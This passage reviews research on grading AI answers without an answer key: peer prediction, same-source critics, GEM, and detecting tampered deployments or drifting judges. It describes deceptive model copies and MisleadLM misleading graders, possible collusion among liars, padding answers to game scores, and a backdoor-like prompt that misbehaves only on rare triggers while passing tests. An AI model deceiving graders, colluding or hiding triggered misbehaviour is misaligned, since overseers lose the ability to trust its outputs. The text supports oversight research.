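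They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who hears an informant. A juror who can work out the case alone learns little from the informant, so the informant's honesty makes little difference. A juror who can't relies on the testimony, so an honest informant helps a great deal and a dishonest one does a lot of damage, and their scores are far apart.

To test whether the method merely rewards answers that resemble the majority's, the researchers used an honest and a deceptive version of each of three models from different companies, so that neither side had a majority. They saw a similar trend with size.

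They also tested MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people when training rewarded it for human approval. This test bears most directly on grader manipulation because nobody had told the model to deceive. Smaller experts were again better at telling its answers from those of an honest model of the same size. However, MisleadLM had not been trained against peer prediction.

### Where the scores were weak

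The detailed results vary much more than these trends suggest. In one test, Qiu and colleagues ran an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. Chance would give 50%. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the share ranged from 44% to 81%.

The average was about 73% for the 14 pairings in which the expert was smaller than the participants, and about 65% for the 14 in which it was larger. But size alone doesn't determine which expert will work. The best result came from an expert larger than the participants (Qwen2.5-7B with copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B), and the worst from one less than half their size (Qwen2.5-3B with copies of Qwen2.5-7B). As an expert, Qwen2.5-3B also did worse than Qwen2.5-7B with every participant, and worse than Qwen2.5-1.5B with five of the six.

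The researchers advise choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but the examiner then needs an answer key for some tasks and has to assume that the expert who does best on those tasks is also the best on the rest.

Telling honest copies from deceptive ones is also easier than telling right answers from wrong ones, because an honest model also makes mistakes. The next table shows how well three kinds of score correlated with correctness. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the columns give the size of the expert or judge. The judge and the consistency method were the two baselines.

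| Method | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did best with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, beating the consistency method at every size and every judge except the largest. With the two largest experts, the correlation was negative, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Peer prediction did worst with the largest expert, where it fell below both alternatives, so a more capable expert is not necessarily a safer choice.

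Even the best correlations are low. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, which limits how high the correlation can go. That limit explains only a small part of the shortfall. If half the answers were right and a bell-shaped score separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would still be about 0.80. Under similar assumptions, a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

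The scores are more useful for comparing averages, because much of the noise in individual answers cancels out. Qiu and colleagues ran Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on all 85 subjects, and the larger models generally scored higher. Across models and subjects, the average score had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. A developer could use the method to compare two versions of a model but should not rely on it to decide whether a particular answer is right. The scores are only relative, so they can't show whether either version is good enough. A full run also uses more compute, 20 to 80 GPU-hours compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

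The correlation varied widely by subject. It was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Each figure comes from a small part of the data, so the exact values are uncertain. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the correlation is higher in the sciences because models have more similar prior beliefs about scientific questions, and their theorem requires similar prior beliefs. Another possible reason is that a correct derivation helps predict the steps of other derivations, whereas isolated facts don't involve such steps.

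This pattern limits the method's value for tasks without an answer key. Mathematics and physics problems often have checkable answers, but the scores were almost useless in the humanities, where a key is harder to write.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and most are tiny by current standards, so the figures can't show how well the method would work on today's strongest models.

### When half the participants lie

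This method scores an answer by how well it predicts the other answers in the group, so the score depends on which other models are in the group. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, using Mistral-7B as the expert. The honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them.

Simple counting explains most of this. Suppose an answer earns 0.92 for each other participant on its own side and loses 0.69 for each on the opposite side:

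| Deceptive copies out of four | Each honest copy's score | Each deceptive copy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | −2.08 |
| 2 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| 3 | −2.08 | 1.14 |

With an even split between honest and deceptive answers, neither side has an advantage in numbers, so the deceptive copies must have had some other advantage. They were the same model following the same instructions, and may have invented similar falsehoods in a similar style. Deceptive answers would score higher if they helped the expert predict each other even slightly better than honest answers did.

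Qiu and colleagues reply that a weaker expert resists this better. When they replaced Mistral-7B with SmolLM-360M, a model about one twentieth the size, the honest copies still scored higher overall with two liars out of four. With three liars, the results were mixed. They also compared honesty and deception for a single participant while the others kept their answers. With the small expert, honesty scored higher overall in every group, even one with a deceptive majority.

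That result is useful for training, where the reward has to make honesty the better choice for each model. It is less useful to an examiner who has one set of answers and wants to know which to trust. She sees only the actual scores, and in a group with three liars, the liars may score higher.

The deceptive copies also were not instructed to work together. Colluding models could all give the same false answer, or all use an unusual phrase that makes their answers easier to predict from each other. Copies of one model might do this without communicating, since each could predict what the others would choose. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone, and they suggest borrowing from research on computer networks that keep working when some machines send false messages.

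## Asking whether two answers share a source

Peer prediction, as Qiu and colleagues used it, needs a model that assigns a probability to the exact text of another answer. In 2025, Zachary Robertson and Sanmi Koyejo replaced this calculation with a question that any chat model can answer. They asked a judge whether two answers came from the same source document, instead of the usual question of which answer is better.

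They call a model in this role a critic, although, unlike the critic in a debate, it doesn't attack either answer. Its instructions are to look for details, facts and names that answers about different documents would be unlikely to share. Two honest summaries of the same news article should have many of these in common. If one summariser changes the facts or leaves most of them out, the critic has fewer matches to find.

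### Scoring the critic's verdicts

The examiner shows the critic some pairs of answers about the same document and some about different documents. She handed out the documents, so she knows which pairs are which. She therefore has an answer key for the critic's question, though not for the quality of the answers. The score is

$$\text{true-positive rate} + \text{true-negative rate} - 1.$$

The true-positive rate is the share of same-source pairs that the critic recognises, and the true-negative rate is the share of different-source pairs that it rejects. The score is the sum of the two rates minus 1, so if the critic recognises 90% of same-source pairs and rejects 80% of different-source pairs, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A critic that labels every pair "same source" gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a critic that guesses also gets 0 on average. An answerer's score is the average over its pairings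 with the other answerers.

The different-source pairs keep vague answers from scoring well. "The article raises important questions" fits almost any article, so a critic that matches it to one document will probably match it to others.

### Why reworking an answer adds no information

The score estimates a form of mutual information, the measure of shared information in Qiu and colleagues' honesty theorem. To define it, compare how often two answers occur together, $p(x,y)$, with how often they would if they were unrelated, $p(x)\,p(y)$. The standard version, named after Claude Shannon, is

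$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \ln \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Robertson and Koyejo used total variation instead, which adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$I_{TV}(X;Y) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{x,y} \left| p(x,y) - p(x)\,p(y) \right|.$$

Both are zero when the answers are unrelated. In the earlier example, two answerers give yes and no equally often and agree 80% of the time on the same question. On different questions they agree 50% of the time, by chance. A critic that labels a pair "same source" whenever the answers agree has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a true-negative rate of 0.5, so the score is 0.3. The total-variation formula also gives 0.3, because this is the best possible critic for these answers.

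The protection against gaming relies on the same principle as the honesty theorem, that altering an answer can't add information about someone else's answer. The general version, the data-processing inequality, also covers information about the source, as long as whoever alters the answer uses only the answer itself. In the example, if one answerer reverses a random fifth of its replies, agreement falls from 80% to 68% and the score falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

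Some changes, such as reversing every reply, leave the information intact, because anyone who knows about the reversal can recover the originals. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, shows that the effect on the score depends on the critic. A critic that still treats agreement as the sign of a shared source now gives −0.3. If the examiner adjusts the critic to the new answers, it learns to treat disagreement as the sign and gives 0.3 again. Mutual information therefore measures how much an answer reveals, not whether it is true.

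### Why a bounded score is easier to certify

Total variation can't exceed 1, while Shannon's measure has no upper limit. If finding a particular surname in one summary raises the chance of finding it in another from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, that match alone adds ln 500, or about 6, to Shannon's measure. A long summary may contain many such details.

Large values of mutual information are very hard to confirm. Robertson and Koyejo adapted an earlier theorem about any method that assumes nothing about the texts and must give a reliable lower limit on the mutual information. By their formula, such a method can rarely certify more than about 17.5 from 1,000 pairs, or about 31 from a million, whatever the true value. The number of pairs needed grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.6 for each further unit.

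The same theorem isn't a real obstacle for total variation. An examiner who tests 100 pairs of each kind and finds rates of 0.9 and 0.8 can estimate the score as 0.7, to within about 0.1. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that a bounded score will work better on ordinary text.

### Honest and dishonest answers in ten kinds of text

Robertson and Koyejo tested two collections of German-to-English translations, seven kinds of summary and one set of reviews of machine-learning papers. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, wrote nearly all the answers, following about 30 instructions for each kind of text. The same model also served as the critic and as the judge that the critic was meant to outperform.

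The researchers counted some of these strategies as good faith, including faithful summaries and ones in an unusual style, such as poetry. The problematic strategies included altering facts, hinting at conspiracies and summarising an article in three points of at most five words each. The study therefore compares honest answers directly with deliberately bad ones, which the tests of flipped verdicts did not do. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, one "faithful" instruction told translators to add statistics where possible, while a translation in words a child could understand counted as low effort.

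The researchers measured the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations and counted a gap above 0.5 as success. The same-source score succeeded in all ten domains. The judge succeeded in four when it was given only the two answers. The paper's text gives the number as six, but its table shows values above 0.5 only for PubMed, CNN/Daily Mail, SamSum and Multi-News. In three other domains, the judge scored the problematic answers higher on average.

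A judge that can't see the article is unlikely to notice an invented fact. When the researchers also showed it the source text, it succeeded in nine domains. The same-source question therefore probably helps an examiner who has the source much less than the ten-to-four result suggests.

Averages over many answers also hide how uncertain the individual scores are. Robertson and Koyejo measured how often a pair of faithful answers scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic answer. For translations and summaries, the critic's AUC on this test was between 0.70 and 0.77. The judge given the source text had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.74, and beat the critic only on literary translations.

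Averaging scores helps when comparing answerers rather than single answers. In *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, Robertson (2025) averaged each answerer's scores over 200 medical summaries and compared four faithful answerers with fifteen problematic ones. The AUC was 0.983, equivalent to ranking 59 of the 60 faithful-problematic pairs correctly.

The same study reduced the number of evaluations needed, which is large because every answerer has to be compared with every other. Robertson found that an answerer's score on a document is roughly its general ability minus the document's difficulty. An answerer with ability 0.5 should score about 0.3 on a document with difficulty 0.2. He used this pattern to fill in missing scores and got nearly the same ranking from a third of the evaluations (rank correlation 0.97). The ranking also changed little when Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o-mini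 as the critic (rank correlation 0.87).

### Surface changes

Robertson and Koyejo then altered the text of summaries of Reddit stories in four ways without changing their meaning. On the original summaries, the critic's AUC had been 0.77, and the AUC of the judge that was given the source text had been 0.66.

| Change | Critic | Judge with source text | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the case of every fifth character | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
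| Adding tags and removing borders | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Adding a fixed string of X's | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Inserting short codes at intervals | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The critic did best every time, but the changes did not cause the whole difference. The judge without the source text could barely tell good-faith summaries from problematic ones even before the changes, so its near-chance results are weak evidence of how robust it is. In the worst case, the judge with the source text lost about 0.12 and the critic lost about 0.07.

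The critic's scores also rose after all four changes, by up to 0.11 for the inserted codes. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the true mutual information, which the critic only estimates. The researchers derived the codes from the context, so two answers about the same story may have received matching codes. Total variation limits how far a score can rise, but even a small rise can change a ranking.

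### Why peer reviews were so hard

On reviews of machine-learning papers, the critic's AUC was only 0.54, and the judge with the source text did no better than guessing. Robertson and Koyejo attribute this to the papers being about twenty times as long as the reviews, so even a good review leaves out most of the content.

The scores suggest another reason. Faithful reviews averaged 0.90, while low-effort reviews and reviews with altered results both averaged 0.89. Any review that names a paper's method and topic identifies the paper, so a critic can easily match two reviews even if one is worthless. The low-effort reviewer had also taken only brief notes, which GPT-4o-mini expanded into a full review using the same template as the others. Reviews by human experts scored 0.82, lower than the low-effort ones.

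News summaries show more clearly that the method detects altered facts better than added falsehoods. Summaries with altered facts scored 0.37, compared with 0.70 for faithful ones. Summaries with invented hints of a conspiracy scored 0.62, because the true details were still there for the critic to match. The human-written summaries that came with the articles scored about the same as those, at 0.64. They were less than half as long as the faithful AI summaries, so they had fewer details for the critic to match.

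The same-source question would work even less well for mathematics problems. Two solutions to the same problem are easy to recognise as such even if both are wrong, so the score would be almost useless for judging correctness. The question suits tasks where a good answer preserves information from a document.

### Shared detail that helps nobody

The most serious gap is that an answerer can raise its score by adding useless details from the source. The data-processing inequality rules this out only when the answerer rewrites its answer without looking at the document again. But an AI system summarising a document usually still has it and can take more details from it.

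Suppose a model must summarise a report on a bridge collapse for a busy official. A useful summary gives the cause and the recommended repairs. The model could also list the report number, the inspectors' names and the dates of every site visit. If other summaries mention any of these details, the critic has more evidence of a shared source, so the model's score rises even though its summary is less useful. If every model learns to add such details, the details will match more often and all the scores will rise.

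Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover the strategy of maximising overlap with the other answers, and that it was not among the 30 or so strategies they tested. The AUC of 0.71 to 0.76 after surface changes therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer used the score as a training reward.

The examiner could make the critic's task harder by drawing the different-source pairs from very similar documents, such as reports by the same inspectors on other bridges. The inspectors' names would then no longer identify the report. This would remove the credit for details that the documents share, but not for details unique to one report, such as its number.

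### GEM and the credit for repeating the authors

This kind of detail can affect scores even when nobody is trying to exploit them, as an older method called GEM shows. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) introduced GEM, which estimates Shannon's mutual information from the probabilities a language model gives to words. As in Qiu and colleagues' later method, the score is the gain in the log probability of one answer after the model has read another. GEM compares a candidate review with a human review of the same paper, and the human review doesn't have to be good. Another model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style so that shared phrasing earns less credit.

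The team compared GEM with GPT-4o as a judge on reviews of 300 conference papers. The table gives the change in score, in standard deviations, after each alteration.

| Alteration | GPT-4o judge | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rephrases the review | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 rephrases the review | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 |
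| Replaced with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 |

Although the first three alterations add nothing of value, they raised the judge's scores but not GEM's. The judge was more sensitive to deleted sentences, but it rated reviews by a model that had read only the abstract higher than reviews by people who had the whole paper.

When Xu and colleagues used GEM to compare AI reviewers with human ones, several large models scored higher than the humans. The team suspected that the models were repeating strengths and weaknesses that the authors had already stated, which human reviewers often leave out to save effort. They therefore measured only the information that a review adds to a given summary $z$:

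$$\ln \Pr(y \mid x, z) - \ln \Pr(y \mid z).$$

Here $x$ is the candidate review and $y$ is the human review used for comparison. If $z$ already mentions a weakness, a candidate that repeats it barely helps predict $y$, so it earns little credit. Some models still outscored the human reviewers when $z$ was the abstract. When $z$ also included the authors' own list of strengths and weaknesses, the human reviewers scored highest.

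This correction is probably the best available way to counter padding with shared detail, but the examiner has to know in advance which details deserve no credit. GEM also needs some original human writing to compare with. If every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, the method might rank GPT-4o first because its output resembles the submitted reviews.

### A retest on seven datasets

Three of GEM's four authors later helped to compare these methods on equal terms in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Thirty of its tests alter the text in ways that should not raise its score, such as rephrasing it, adding empty sentences or making every opinion more extreme. Another 37 damage the text in ways that should lower its score, such as deleting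 sentences or reversing a reviewer's verdict.

They also introduced a claim-by-claim version of the same-source score. A model splits the comparison text into statements, and the critic marks which ones the candidate answer supports. The score is the share of statements supported in the matching text minus the share supported in unrelated texts. If an answer supports seven of the ten statements in the matching text and one of the eight in an unrelated text, it scores 0.70 − 0.125 = 0.575.

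| Method | Manipulation raised the score (30 tests) | Damage did not lower the score (37 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source question, whole answers | 0 | 15 |
| Same-source question, claim by claim | 0 | 3 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| Four judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |

Constant scores would also pass these manipulation tests, so the first row is less impressive than it looks. The 15 failures in the last column show that the whole-answer version often misses real changes. Turning positive conference reviews negative and negative ones positive hardly changed its score. Cutting medical answers to about a tenth of their length even raised it, by 0.34 standard deviations. The whole-answer question tests only whether an answer's subject is obvious, which it can be even in a short answer.

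The claim-by-claim version is much more convincing because it did well in both columns. Its three failures all involved answers written from little information, such as a headline and an opening paragraph. It didn't penalise these answers, but the strongest judges did worse on the same three datasets, where they preferred these answers to the originals.

The choice of question seems to matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the critic in both same-source versions, and no manipulation raised its scores. When the same model was an ordinary judge, 20 of the 30 manipulations raised its scores.

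On ordinary answers, the best judge's scores still correlated more strongly with human ratings than any score based on mutual information did. This held on all four datasets with suitable human ratings, where the best judges' correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.63 and the claim-by-claim score's from 0.20 to 0.47. An examiner could keep a judge for routine grading and run the claim-by-claim score alongside it. If the judge's scores rise during training but the claim-by-claim score doesn't, she has a reason to read the answers.

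Five of the seven datasets used a trusted reference as the comparison text, which comes close to having an answer key. Only the other two, both sets of peer reviews, used other participants' answers, as an examiner without a key would have to.

Xu and colleagues also worked out how well the theorem holds for an estimated score. If the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, a manipulation can raise the expected score by at most $2\varepsilon$. But the limit on the error has to hold for manipulated answers too, and training a model against the critic would push it toward the answers on which the critic is most wrong. The team tested only fixed manipulations and recommends that future tests include an adversary that searches for better ones.

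### Repeated runs of one model

All these methods compare an answer with a second one, and errors in the second answer lower the score. Suppose the source is a single yes-or-no fact and each answer is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. One answer then has Shannon mutual information of 0.37 nats with the source but only 0.22 nats with the other answer.

In the 2026 paper, Robertson proposes measuring the information about the source itself by running one model repeatedly. The examiner first decides which answers count as the same. She then runs the model twice on one task. If the two answers differ, the score is −1. If they match, she runs it on randomly chosen tasks until the same answer appears again, and the score is the number of those runs minus 1.

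Suppose a criticism appears in 80% of the model's reviews of one paper but in only 10% of its reviews overall. It takes ten runs on average to see it again, so the expected score is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7. If the criticism is instead a stock phrase that appears in 80% of all reviews, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. The method therefore rewards answers that are both repeatable and specific to the task.

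The method would reward a repeatable, specific mistake just as well. The proof also assumes that the model behaves the same way in every run and doesn't adapt to the test. The paper is purely theoretical, so how the method would work on real text is unknown.

### Shared information in training

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, used mutual information to train models on mathematics without an answer key. Three small models answered each problem in turn, and the last one saw the others' answers before giving its own. For each earlier answer, the researchers measured how much it raised the log probability of the final answer. They called this gain $r$ and multiplied the size of that model's training step by

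$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{r/3}}.$$

An answer that raised the log probability by 3 got a weight of 0.27, and one that lowered it by 3 got 0.73. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. Feng and colleagues say the weighting corrects less informative answers more strongly. That explanation is puzzling, because the formula trains each model to repeat its own answer, even a bad one.

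The experiment doesn't test whether a model would game the score. The gain only set the size of each step, and a higher gain made the step smaller, so the models had no incentive to increase it. Testing for gaming would require rewarding a model directly for its same-source score while a hidden reader checks whether the answers fill up with names, dates and report numbers.

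## A changed system whose answers still look right

The same-source question, like every check before it, relies on a system's answers, so it may miss a change to the system that leaves those answers intact. The tampering here is with the system under evaluation, but a judge consists of the same kinds of parts. A record of the judge's software and prompts can therefore reveal a change that a fixed set of test answers might miss.

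A deployed AI system includes a model, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools the model can use, the documents it can search, the supporting software and often a program that edits the output before anyone sees it. Changing any of these can change what the system does, even if its name stays the same.

### One clean system and six altered ones

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), Su, Xiang and colleagues compared a clean deployment with six altered ones, each with only one of these components changed. They gave every deployment 120 invented tasks, such as answering factual questions, applying a policy and refusing to reveal a secret. They repeated this for three pairs of original and substitute models, with three random seeds per pair, which produced 7,560 scored examples (7 deployments × 120 tasks × 9 runs).

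The graders ranged from simple rules to GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The table gives the share of answers that each accepted.

| Grader | Clean system | Altered systems (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 points |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 points |

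The standard rules accepted the altered systems 88.6% of the time, Qwen3-8B 89.3%, and GPT-5-nano 94.1%. Su and colleagues explain that most of the altered systems' answers were still correct, and that a better judge recognises more of those correct answers. A judge that accepts a correct answer from an altered system has graded it properly, so these figures are not false-positive rates.

Su and colleagues' results support the claim that a better judge of answers is not necessarily better at noticing a changed system. Their stronger conclusion, that blindness increases with the strength of the grader, goes a little too far. Qwen3-8B also accepted more of the clean system's answers than the standard rules did, and its gap between the clean and altered systems was slightly wider. Only GPT-5-nano had a clearly narrower gap, and it ran with minimal reasoning.

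Asking directly about tampering didn't help either. The researchers told GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that showed signs that the system had departed from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of the clean system's outputs and 52.6% of those from the system with an altered prompt, so it did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart.

Output tests did catch some alterations when the tasks happened to exercise the changed behaviour. After the change to the tools, for example, acceptance under the standard rules fell to 64% on tasks about choosing a tool but stayed near 100% on most others. Stricter marking could not replace suitable tasks, because when the researchers used the strict rules and required 90% of answers to pass, the clean system failed along with all six altered ones.

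A substitution can even improve the score. Secretly replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B raised acceptance under the standard rules from 92.8% to 100%.

### A limit on every output test

Su and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any grader, however capable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between the two systems' outputs over the test inputs, measured by total variation, as in the same-source score. If each system always gives the same output to the same input, $\varepsilon$ is simply the share of inputs on which the two differ. For any test that uses $N$ randomly drawn inputs and the outputs they produce,

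$$\left|\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{altered}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{clean})\right| \le N\varepsilon.$$

The test gains at most $N\varepsilon$ over guessing, so if $\varepsilon$ is zero, drawing more samples doesn't help. Suppose the systems differ on one input in 1,000 and the examiner draws 50. Her chance of drawing any input that exposes the difference is at most 5%. If she draws none, she sees exactly what the clean system would have produced, so no judge could tell the two systems apart from those outputs. A test that wrongly flags the clean system 5% of the time can therefore flag the altered one at most 10% of the time.

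When $\varepsilon$ is above zero, enough samples will reveal the change. The general method in the proof needs about 740 samples to detect a shift of 10% with an error rate of 5%, and about 74,000 for a shift of 1%. If the system is perfectly repeatable and the examiner has kept the clean system's answers, a single mismatch proves a change, and 300 inputs would expose a 1% shift about 95% of the time.

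Hosted models are rarely that repeatable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services that ran the same open models, with random sampling turned off. The services' outputs never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies.

Su and colleagues tested how much harm an almost invisible change could do by altering one system's prompt so that it misbehaved only on certain inputs, none of which appeared in the ordinary tests. Its decisions on those tests always matched the unaltered system's. On 58 of the inputs meant to trigger misbehavior, 81% of its outputs were harmful. The figures for two other models were 48% and 100%, and the most capable of the three had the highest rate.

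Su and colleagues treat this as a case where $\varepsilon$ is zero, but they compared decisions, not the exact text. For the other two models, they report only that at least 96.6% of decisions matched. If 3.4% of decisions differ, $N\varepsilon$ exceeds 1 at 30 samples, and the bound no longer rules anything out. The experiment still shows that passing a normal test suite is weak evidence of how a system behaves on inputs outside it.

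An examiner can test inputs outside the suite, since the bound covers only inputs drawn from the usual distribution. But if one input in a million triggers the bad behaviour, a random search will take about a million tries on average to find one.

### Recognising a model from its answers

If the supplier has swapped the model itself, the outputs usually shift, and a statistical test may detect the change. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that measures how likely the genuine model would have been to write each response, then counts the unusually unlikely ones. With a few hundred requests, it detected a provider that used a different model for 10% of them. It also kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services tested in their plain form.

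Subtler swaps are harder to catch. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of full models from that of compressed versions, which are cheaper to run, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time. A statistical comparison of outputs did better with larger models. When only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, though, it flagged a swap about as rarely as it did for an honest provider.

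Su and colleagues also tried a method of this kind, which identified the right model out of three 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But identifying the model doesn't help when someone has changed the prompt, the tools or another component around it.

### A fingerprint for each component

The examiner can instead check the components directly. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and in practice even a one-character edit produces a different code. When she tests the system, the examiner records each component's code as its fingerprint. Later she computes the codes again and compares them with the recorded ones.

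The record is used to check the system rather than its answers, so it works as well on an unsolved research problem as on school arithmetic. It also shows which component changed. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the code for the system prompt should have begun with c23ca1 but began with f957c9, while the codes for the other five components matched.

In the main experiment, the fingerprints detected every altered system and flagged no clean ones. This result follows from the design, because each alteration changed a component on the list.

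The first limit is that fingerprints miss changes to anything not on the list. When the researchers raised the model's temperature, a setting they had left off the list, a third of the outputs changed but the fingerprints still matched. They also moved the selective misbehaviour from the prompt to an unlisted component. This version passed both the ordinary tests and the fingerprint check, but 86.2% of its outputs on the 58 special inputs were harmful. Adding the missing component to the list closes that gap, but the examiner can't be sure the list is complete.

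The second limit is that fingerprints flag harmless edits. When Su and colleagues reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning, the fingerprint changed but the system's decisions did not. A minor software update had the same result. A developer who updates a product every week will see many such mismatches, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

That decision can be difficult even when everyone knows about the change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line the company added to its coding tool's system prompt in April 2026 to shorten replies. The line passed several weeks of internal testing, but after release one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line. Anthropic would have learned nothing new from a fingerprint, but an outside examiner would have learned from it that the tool needed testing again.

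### Who vouches for the fingerprint

An outside examiner usually must rely on the supplier to report the fingerprints. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder with enough control, could report the old ones. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against this.

Special hardware offers a stronger guarantee. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't alter unnoticed, and the chip signs a statement of what it has loaded there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to tie the fingerprints of a model, the test code and the test questions to a signed result. A user can later check that her answers come from the model that produced that result. Users must still trust the chip's maker, and the fingerprints cover only what somebody chose to include.

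Their prototype also cost about 48 times as much per word as running the model on an ordinary graphics processor, mainly because the sealed area had no access to one. Newer graphics processors have their own secure modes. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one with 64 requests at a time, the secure mode reduced its output by less than 3%.

Developers have begun to use such hardware for commercial models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which outside organisations tested one of Google's Gemini models inside a sealed environment. The trial was meant to keep the questions secret from Google and the model secret from the testers, but the same kind of hardware could also certify which model was tested.

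### When the grader changes

An examiner can more easily detect changes to her own grader, because she usually has its prompts and software and can fingerprint them. This is worth doing even if she tests the grader after every edit. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits to a grader's instructions could preserve its accuracy on a standard benchmark while lowering it by up to 27.9 percentage points on other material. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a tool for running graders, automatically saves the settings and software versions of each run.

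If the judge is a hosted model, she can't fingerprint the model itself. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends reporting the model's version and the date of access, but *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) warns that some providers can change which model a name refers to. To check for such changes, that study had each judge score the same 12 essays at the beginning, middle and end of data collection.

Even a minor update can make a judge give nearly everything the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had two successive versions of Mistral-Small score the same 300 machine-learning proposals. The newer version gave 93% of them an identical score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading only the comments would probably not have noticed a problem. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a fixed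 set of proposals before using it, which takes about 200 calls.

Rescoring fixed answers also helps when a system's scores suddenly drop and the examiner doesn't know whether the system or the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) mixed a fixed set of human-labelled answers into the stream the judge was scoring. Changes in the system can't affect these old answers, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. The method detected a switch of judge from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system. The human labels help show whether the new judge is better or worse, but the old scores are enough to detect a change, so the idea also works for tasks without an answer key.

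The examiner has to account for how often she checks the scores. Li found that a common statistical test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however many times the examiner checks.

She also has to choose the fixed answers carefully, because the bound on output tests applies to judges too. The newer Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones, so testing it on a fixed set of code reviews would not have revealed the failure.
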